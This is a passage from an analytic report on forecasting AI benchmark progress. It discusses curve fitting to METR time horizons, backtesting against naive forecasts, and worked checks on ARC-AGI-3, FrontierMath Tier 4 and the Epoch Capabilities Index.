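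Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall, and used the same curve for every AI model. The curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than the line did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

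A flat stretch like this can make the horizon jump even when ability grows steadily. Suppose ability grows by two units a year, and difficulty normally rises by one unit each time human time doubles. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises by only one unit overall. The horizon would usually double every six months, but after reaching two minutes it would double almost four times in six months and then return to the old pace. Someone who fitted a curve during those six months would forecast explosive growth.

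This distortion seems to have had little effect on METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). So the published horizons appear to track ability well, even where they are less accurate as estimates of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

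The same curve may not hold for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily, hardly at all or very steeply as tasks lengthen from one day to one month, and results on shorter tasks can't show which. A forecast of a one-month horizon therefore assumes a conversion from time to difficulty that can't be tested with METR's older suite.

### Forecasting with several curves

When the data can't separate the curves, the forecaster can report all the plausible ones. Ideally, the forecaster chooses them before seeing their forecasts and gives a reason for each, such as a limit on computing power for a sigmoid or AI's growing role in research for an accelerating curve. The forecaster should then fit every curve on the same scale, with the same models and the same measure of error. Anyone who combines the forecasts into one number should publish the weights, because they reflect judgement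 more than data.

The forecaster can then shorten the forecast until the curves agree within the tolerable error. In the invented example with a 5-hour horizon, the exponential gives 20 hours after one year, and the other curves give 15 to 38 hours, all within a factor of two of the exponential. After two years the curves range from 32 to 360 hours, so a user who can tolerate a factor of two should forecast only about one year ahead. In practice the limit is shorter, because scatter and measurement error add to the forecast error.

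Moss's three curves that keep rising give mean dates between November 2027 and September 2028 for a one-month horizon, which may be close enough for someone who can accept an error of a year. For a 125-year horizon, the mean dates are more than two and a half years apart. The saturating curve fits the data about as well and almost never reaches either threshold, so anyone who publishes one of these dates also needs a reason to think that progress won't level off first.

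## What backtests show about forecasts from short histories

When several curves fit the past about equally well, a forecaster can use backtests to check which would have given good forecasts in earlier years. In a backtest, the forecaster makes a forecast using only data from before a past date, then compares it with what followed. Farmer and Lafond ran thousands of backtests on the costs of 53 technologies. AI benchmarks have much shorter histories, so they allow far fewer.

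### How to run a backtest

1. Choose a cutoff date in the past.
2. Hide every result from after that date.
3. Fit the trend to the results that remain. The shape of the curve and the list of record-setting models must also depend only on those results.
4. Forecast the hidden results at the distance that matters to the user.
5. Record the errors.
6. Move the cutoff forward and repeat.

An expanding-window test fits each forecast to all the data before its cutoff. A rolling-window test drops the oldest data as the cutoff moves, so every fit uses the same length of history. Cutoffs should ideally be at least one forecast distance apart, because overlapping test periods share some results, which makes their errors dependent. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), a comparison of general forecasting methods, spaces eight cutoffs per series this way.

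The six time horizons from the worked example allow three small backtests with an expanding window, each forecasting the next model.

| Last model in the fit | Model to forecast | Trend forecast | "No change" forecast | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 1 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 34 min | 3 h 34 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 40 min | 5 h 20 min | 11 h 59 min |

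The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 0.58 doublings, or a factor of 1.5, for the trend forecasts and 0.89 doublings, or a factor of 1.9, for the "no change" forecasts. All three trend forecasts were too low, perhaps because the pace had risen since GPT-4, but three forecasts are too few to tell.

### Comparing with a naive forecast

A naive forecast requires no fitted trend. The simplest is "no change", which assumes that the best result so far will stand. (Ho and colleagues also call their extension of the ECI trend to 2028 naive, but that is a fitted trend.) The comparison gives a skill score:

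$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the trend forecast}}{\text{error of the naive forecast}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the naive forecast. In the METR example, the trend's skill is 0.34.

A forecast can look better than it is if it isn't compared with a prediction of no change. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The scenario's prediction missed by 10.5 percentage points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5.

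On a benchmark that rises steadily, a forecast of no change is easy to beat over longer horizons. A harder test is to compare the trend with a forecast that repeats the latest period's gain. If the trend isn't more accurate, the older data haven't improved the forecast.

General progress can also make a method look more accurate than it is. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tests ways of choosing a few benchmarks whose scores predict a model's scores on the rest. One test used older models to choose the benchmarks and newer models to check the predictions. The newer models scored far higher, which inflated the ordinary $R^2$. After an adjustment for this general rise, no method had an $R^2$ above zero at the January 2025 cutoff on Epoch AI's data.

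### How hindsight gets in

A backtest should use the data as they stood at the cutoff, but researchers often have only the latest version. The first METR backtest above used horizons from the January 2026 suite. With METR's older values, the trend would have forecast 1 hour 57 minutes for GPT-5, compared with a measured horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes in those same values. The revision alone raised GPT-5's margin above the forecast from 18% to 42%.

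Some of the data didn't exist at the cutoff. METR first released its chart in March 2025, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and added points as new models came out until Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Forecasters could have followed the data as it grew only during those 14 months. A backtest with a cutoff in 2023 uses measurements that METR made later, on tasks that included some it wrote to extend the history back to GPT-2.

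The choice of benchmark can leak information too. Someone who picks well-known benchmarks in 2026 will mostly pick ones on which models improved, because people lose interest in tests where scores stay flat. A forecaster in 2022 couldn't have known which ones those would be. This selection makes trend forecasts look better, compared with a forecast of no change, than they would have been in practice.

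Researchers can also leak information into a backtest by hiding scattered scores instead of whole models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a method for filling in missing benchmark scores. Its stricter test trained the method only on models released before each of 27 target models. BenchPress predicted a new model's remaining scores to within 4.83 points when given five of its scores, and to within 2.57 points when given ten. That is accurate enough to help fill gaps in a benchmark history, but the method needs some of the new model's scores first, so it doesn't forecast future progress.

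### Forecasts from computing power

David Owen's backtests for Epoch AI used training compute instead of dates. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises the results. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Each task had only tens of data points, so Owen used curves with few parameters. He fitted them to the models with less compute, then forecast the held-out scores of the models with more.

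A sigmoid fitted to scores averaged over a whole benchmark missed by 6 percentage points on average when extended to ten times as much compute. Single tasks were harder to predict. Errors were below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Forecasts were also poor when the fit included only weak models and scores later rose steeply.

Owen's test assumed that the forecaster knew how much compute future models would use. It also held out models by compute rather than release date, so it didn't test predictions of when scores would improve. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite a doubling time of nine months for the compute used in large training runs. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, and a forecast of scores for a date that far ahead would also include the error in predicting compute.

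Averaging helps because single tasks often improve suddenly, but at different times. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, saw this in the results for the eight model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words barely improved across the smaller models, then rose quickly. The plain average over all benchmarks also rose sharply at the largest model sizes, because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic tests. When Finnveden gave each of the 11 benchmark categories equal weight, this rise was much less sharp.

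Averaging also cancels independent errors. If forecasts for 20 tasks typically miss by 15 points each and the misses are unrelated, the forecast for the average misses by about 3.4 points. If the misses have a correlation of 0.2, it misses by about 7 points, because averaging can't remove errors the tasks share, such as those caused by a new training method that improves performance on every task. A forecast for the average is also less useful to someone worried about one capability.

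In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on thousands of open-weight models. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models should not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period, then checked it against models from the following three months. They did this three times for each of six benchmarks.

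Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid as a limit that 98% of models were meant to fall below. The actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignored compute. A more flexible curve fitted the original data about as well as the sigmoid but missed the intended share by 2.4 points in the next period. On four benchmarks the limit hardly moved, but on difficult maths problems newer models exceeded it more often than they should have. More models from the same period would not have prevented that error, because the limit was moving. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute within the range they had already seen, so the results don't show how well the curve extends to larger models.

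### Six routes from date or compute to a score

Pimpale and colleagues backtested frontier forecasts directly. Their data came from 38 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran six benchmarks on open-weight models. They compared six routes to a benchmark score, starting from either the release date or the training compute. Two of the routes go straight to the score with a sigmoid. The other four go through an intermediate measure of general capability, $z$:

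$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the date or the logarithm of compute, and $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are fitted parameters. $z$ is either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation only to frontier models but the second to all models, so the two-step routes use more data.

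The backtest split the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. Each route was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and finally fitted to the first three and tested on the last. Only frontier models counted towards the error. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

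| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from release date, then the benchmark score from PC-1, and typically missed by about 8 percentage points. The same method with Elo in place of PC-1 came next, at 9.5 points. The difference could be luck, because test groups contained few frontier models, and the test skipped groups that had none. Pimpale and colleagues warn that having so few models makes the errors noisy. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

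The table doesn't include a forecast of no change, which makes 0.082 difficult to judge. Over two months, the best score on a benchmark might have changed by less than 8 points. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool, so a backtest that uses later ratings may include some hindsight.

Release dates have this advantage only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, release date was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 0.146 compared with 0.068 for PC-1. Developers release small and large models at the same time, so the date alone is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score.

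### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used Elo ratings to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents. PC-1 had done slightly better, but they used Elo because many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. They tested 17 models themselves on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They had METR's RE-Bench scores for only eight models.

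They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. They forecast RE-Bench scores only for a simple scaffold.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores known at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. The table uses the best-scaffold forecasts where they exist, because the outcomes are also best scores. The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, where available.

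| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecasts beat a forecast of "no change" on all three benchmarks, with skills of 0.34, 0.66 and 0.23. The first figure depends heavily on the starting score. It would be 0.76 if measured from 55%, the best score in the survey before o3.

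The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high. It was also above about 84%, the highest possible score for a model that fails every problem in which OpenAI's audit found serious faults. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80%, partly because 87% of the benchmark's problems had been solved by at least one of the models it ran. Both findings could be right, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

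On Cybench, the forecast was 16 percentage points too low. The benchmark has only 40 tasks, so the error equals six or seven tasks, which is still more than chance would usually explain in a single test. The starting score may have been out of date. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges that the survey's organisers did not know at the time about an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute.

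RE-Bench had the largest miss relative to the progress made. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach a score of 1, the human expert baseline, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 about a year before the central date but inside the interval. The result isn't directly comparable with the forecast, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast assumed little effort to improve the scaffold. An interval of nearly eight years was reasonable with eight data points, but too wide for most people to plan around.

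Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for reasoning models' use of extra computing power. That may explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench. The three outcomes provide less evidence than three independent tests would, since the same advances in AI probably raised all three scores.

### Forecasts from a sequence of records

Instead of fitting scores against dates, a forecaster can look at how the size of successive improvements changes. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, developed this approach on speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They had 1,731 world records in 25 categories, far more per category than any AI benchmark provides. Their power law for the size $s_t$ of the $t$-th improvement is

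$$\ln s_t = \alpha + \beta \ln t + e_t$$

If $\beta$ is −1, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth as large as the first. Erdil and Sevilla fitted one version of the model to each category separately. They also fitted a second version, a random-effects model, that pooled the categories so that estimates for those with few records could also use data from the others.

The table gives the errors in forecasting the size of each later improvement, using a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

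| Forecasts start after | No improvement | Power law, each category alone | Power law, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 records | 3.55% | 3.54% | 3.29% |
| 5 records | 3.31% | 3.17% | 3.16% |
| 10 records | 3.33% | 3.22% | 3.20% |
| 20 records | 1.35% | 1.23% | 1.22% |
| 30 records | 1.36% | 1.25% | 1.27% |

After three records, fitting each category alone gave almost no advantage over the naive forecast, while pooling reduced the error by 7%. From five records on, the two methods did about equally well, although the pooled one used only the records before the starting point and the other could also use every later record before the one it was forecasting.

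A few huge improvements that no method predicted account for most of these errors. Measured by average absolute error, which gives these improvements less weight, the pooled version's advantage after ten records was 23% instead of 4%.

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the pooled model to machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. They measured improvements in the logit of the error rate and hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. They fitted the model to an average of 3.8 improvements per benchmark, and to as few as two. The model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement, a reduction of 30%.

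That reduction overstates how useful the method would be in practice. Every hidden result was a new record, so the naive forecast was certain to be wrong, and the test did not cover predicting when a record would come. Erdil and Sevilla also hid the last improvement on each benchmark rather than all results after one date, so the fit could include later records from other benchmarks. Even the size of an improvement remained very uncertain, with the top of the 95% range about 54 times the bottom.

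For speedruns, the paper also forecast dates, by simulating both the gaps between records and the size of each improvement. Eight weeks ahead, the error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change, a reduction of 21%. This test used histories of 15 to 45 records. The longest machine-learning history had 14, so none of the benchmarks would have had enough records to be included.

### How many points, and how far ahead

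A fitted pattern can start to beat a naive forecast of the next step with about five results, and pooling similar histories can help when there are even fewer results. This evidence comes mostly from speedrunning, and the gains were small. For forecasts one year ahead, backtests on the three agent benchmarks suggest that data from 8 to 17 models can be enough to beat a forecast of "no change", but not enough to forecast reliably to within 10 percentage points.

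Nobody yet knows how often prediction intervals for benchmark trends contain the actual result. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contained it only 60% of the time, it would take about 29 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. METR's history covers about seven years. If the first fit needs three of them, the remaining four allow four separate one-year forecasts or a single three-year one.

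Adding benchmarks provides less evidence than their number suggests, because the same models set most of the records. In the 2025 survey, between 70% and 87% of participants' 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the hundreds of intervals were forecasts of only five results, all from the same year.

Backtests over short periods can't show how well forecasts work several years ahead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which concerns AI systems that make forecasts, warns that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. The same caution applies to benchmark trends, because a change of pace that barely matters after two months can make a three-year forecast badly wrong. Owen's test comes closest to covering a period that long, but it assumes the forecaster already knows how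 much compute future models will use. The best evidence on forecasts for a date several years away comes from technologies such as solar panels and transistors, which may be more predictable than AI benchmarks.

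## Applying the checks to three benchmark histories

It makes sense to start with the checks that take only minutes, because many benchmark histories fail a simple check, and backtests and curve comparisons take a lot of work. The order below is a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established procedure.

### The checks in order

1. State the target, the forecast distance and the tolerable error. Stop if any of the three is missing, because nothing later can then count as a pass or a failure.
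2. Count the independent points. Models that one developer released on the same day count as roughly one. With fewer than five, don't publish a numerical forecast.
3. Compare the span of the history with the forecast distance. If the distance is more than half the span, shorten it, or show that even the wide random-walk interval is within the tolerance.
4. Look for a break. If the pace may have changed, forecast from both the long window and the recent one, and shorten the distance until they agree within the tolerance.
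5. Add measurement error to the prediction interval. Shorten the distance if the interval becomes too wide. Stop if the newest scores are at the limit of the test.
6. Check which models and versions of the test the history covers. If the tasks, the scaffold or the computing budget changed and no models link the two sides, treat them as two histories and go back to step 2.
7. Compare curves, and shorten the distance until the plausible ones agree within the tolerance.
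8. Backtest the forecast at the same distance. If it doesn't beat both "no change" and a repeat of the latest gain, use the simpler forecast. If the history is too short for a backtest, publish the forecast as untested.

The five points and the two-to-one ratio are starting values for a typical amount of scatter, and noisy histories need more.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents on turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026. The best score at the time was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

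Suppose that in September a forecaster wanted to predict the best score three months later to within 15 percentage points. Three scores are too few, so the forecaster should stop at step 2. To show what would go wrong otherwise, the table extends a least-squares line and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, both fitted to the three scores. The first score should be dated 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

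| Date | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2026 | 63% | 82% |
| 3 December 2026 | 77% | 95% |
| 3 March 2027 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 3 September 2027 | 148% | almost 100% |

The two forecasts differ by more than the tolerance within six weeks. The line eventually gives impossible scores, so the sigmoid is the more sensible choice. It appears to fit very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.998 on the logit scale, which is high enough to rule out a flat trend even with three points.

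Two other records from the same months show that this close fit was luck. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The three-point sigmoid predicts best scores of 9% and 25% on those dates. Refitting it to all five records barely changes its steepness but increases the scatter sixfold. The 95% prediction interval for 13 October then runs from 2.5% to 99.5%, so five points aren't enough here either.

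The test conditions also changed. When Claude Opus 4.8 set its record, ARC Prize reworded the default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize's testing limit was $10,000 at the time, whereas Astra's run cost about $26,000. Because time was short, ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort. Astra's 62.7% came from maximum effort, and it scored 54.8% at high effort.

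The choice of harness, ARC Prize's word for a scaffold, matters even more. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On the same day, ARC Prize reported scores for Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. That 37-point gap is larger than the 33-point gain from Claude Opus 5 to Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

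Mixing scores from the two harnesses greatly overstates the pace of improvement. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and acknowledges that TNW used it in its own launch coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92.

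ARC Prize's *Results* gives newer scores of 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and 100% for GPT-6.2 a week later. Before adding them to the history, a forecaster must find out which harness produced them. If it was the Standard harness, the best score rose by 35 points in 40 days, and both curves in the table were much too low. If it was the Provider Adapter, the scores belong to a separate history that started at 99.9% and had almost no room to rise.

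ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't support a numerical forecast over any time horizon. The Standard-harness history was too short and too erratic in September, and the newer scores either saturate the benchmark or don't belong in that history.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026. In between, Epoch AI replaced the test with a corrected version.

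Epoch AI's reports fill in some of the gaps. *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. With these four scores, the history up to May has six points over ten months, which is enough to try a forecast four months ahead, again with a tolerance of 15 percentage points.

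Each of these scores is imprecise. Epoch AI keeps two of the 50 problems public and scores models on the other 48, so one problem is worth about 2 points. GPT-5 Pro's record beat the next model's score by one problem. Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete three problems because of software errors, and Epoch AI marked them incorrect. At a score of 48%, the standard error is about 7 points.

Testing conditions varied as well. Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and reran only some of the models. It tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the developer's website instead of with its usual software.

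OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. There is no sign that this access inflated its models' scores, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 problems and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

The faulty problems mattered much more. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). When Epoch AI calculates the ECI, it treats 40% of the old problems as faulty and rescales the old scores so that 60% becomes 100%. The rescaling assumes that no model could get credit for a faulty problem. Models scored on both versions would be a better way to link the old and new scores, but the rescaling is enough for a rough check.

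| Best score | Month | As published | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch | July 2025 | about 5% | about 8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 63% |
| Best in May | May 2026 | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra, corrected version | September 2026 | 97.6% | not needed |

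A sigmoid fitted to the six published scores up to May, with dates rounded to the nearest month, gives 78% for September, with a 95% prediction interval from 48% to 93%. Astra's score was above that interval. A sigmoid fitted to the rescaled scores gives 95%, with an interval from 84% to 98.5%. Epoch AI published the corrections in June, so a forecaster could have made the second forecast almost three months before Astra came out.

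This was a good forecast, but it is only one, and whoever chose the records did so afterwards, with some hindsight. It suggests that in June the history could support a forecast about three months ahead, provided the forecaster allowed for the faulty problems.

This benchmark's history can't support another forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's score of 97.6% as nearly the maximum. If Epoch AI still leaves out the two public problems, that score means 40 of 41, so a later model can gain only one problem. A slightly better model and a vastly better one would both score 100%.

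The last score is also weak evidence of the pace up to September. With 40 of 41 problems solved, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 87% to 99.9%. On the logit scale, where a sigmoid becomes a straight line, that interval is nearly as wide as the whole rise since July 2025. Adding the point to the fit would hardly narrow the range of possible rates of progress. A forecaster could safely predict that the best score in 2027 will be above 90%, but that would be true whether the pace doubled or progress stopped.

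The forecast distance is now zero, so a harder test has to start a new history. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model solves one by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets the same budget, $300 per problem, which avoids one of the old test's weaknesses. Astra solved two problems (3%), so this history starts where scores are too low to measure progress precisely. It will need several more records before anyone can fit a trend to it.

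### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has no maximum score and a much denser history, so it can pass more of the checks. A useful test is to forecast the best score for 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, using only data up to and including GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. A reasonable tolerance is 7 points, about half a year of progress.

In Epoch AI's table of scores as of 1 September 2026, 11 models released from April 2024 through GPT-5 each beat every earlier model. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 17.7 points a year and gives a forecast of 170.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 95% prediction interval from 165.7 to 175.0. Astra scored 167, about 3 points below the central forecast and inside the interval.

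Some of the 11 points come from closely related models. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, and later did the same with o3 and o4-mini. Keeping only the better model of each pair leaves nine points. The table compares the fit to these nine points with three other fits.

| Data | Points a year | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 records | 17.7 | 170.3 | 165.7–175.0 |
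| Best record on each of 9 dates | 17.6 | 170.2 | 164.5–175.9 |
| Reasoning models only, best on each of 6 dates | 14.0 | 165.4 | 158.4–172.4 |
| 11 records from Epoch AI's December 2025 scores | 17.0 | 169.1 | 164.2–174.1 |

The history spans only 1.3 years and the forecast distance is 1.1 years, so the history fails the two-to-one check. If deviations from the trend accumulate as in a random walk, the nine dates give an interval from 152 to 184. This interval is far outside the tolerance, and a cautious forecaster would have chosen a shorter distance.

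Checking for a break also reveals a problem with the window. It starts in April 2024, when the pace appears to have changed, but reasoning models arrived five months later. Epoch AI fits them separately, and its trend for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the trend for other models. A line fitted from April 2024 includes this one-off jump in the yearly pace. Fitting only the six reasoning-model records avoids the problem and gives a forecast 1.6 points too low instead of 3.3 points too high. Nobody could have known in August 2025 which fit would do better, but publishing both forecasts would have given a range of 165 to 170, which contains the actual score.

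A forecast of no change would have missed by 17 points, so the 11-record trend has a skill of 0.8. A forecast that repeats the previous year's gain is much harder to beat. The best score rose by 20 points in the year to August 2025, and continuing at that rate gives 171, which misses by only about a point more than the fitted trend.

None of this is a true backtest, because the scores come from an index that Epoch AI refitted after the cutoff with newer models and benchmarks. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but by September the score was 162.5. Revisions can also change which models count as records. In Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well behind it, while the later scores reverse this. The effect on the forecast was only about a point, but the December scores also postdate the cutoff.

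The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because successive records are not independent even without the same-day pairs. For example, o3-pro is a version of o3. The April 2024 starting date also relies on a break that Epoch AI identified later.

A forecast from Epoch AI itself comes closer to a fair test. It used 13 reasoning-model records up to June 2026, from data Epoch AI collected two days before Astra's release. The forecast for 3 September was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each line, so it includes measurement error. Astra scored 1.7 points above the forecast. However, the forecast covered only 86 days, so its success doesn't show how well the trend works a year ahead.

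With Astra included, the reasoning-model history has 14 records over two years. If the trend is fixed, a straight line through them predicts the best score one year after Astra to within about 4 points. If deviations accumulate, the margin at one year is about 12 points, and it exceeds the tolerance of 7 after about five months. The ECI therefore supports a forecast about five months ahead under either assumption. Assuming a fixed trend, the two-to-one rule allows a forecast up to a year ahead, to early September 2027. Anyone forecasting that far ahead should check each new record against the forecast, because another jump like the one in September 2024 would use up most of the tolerance.
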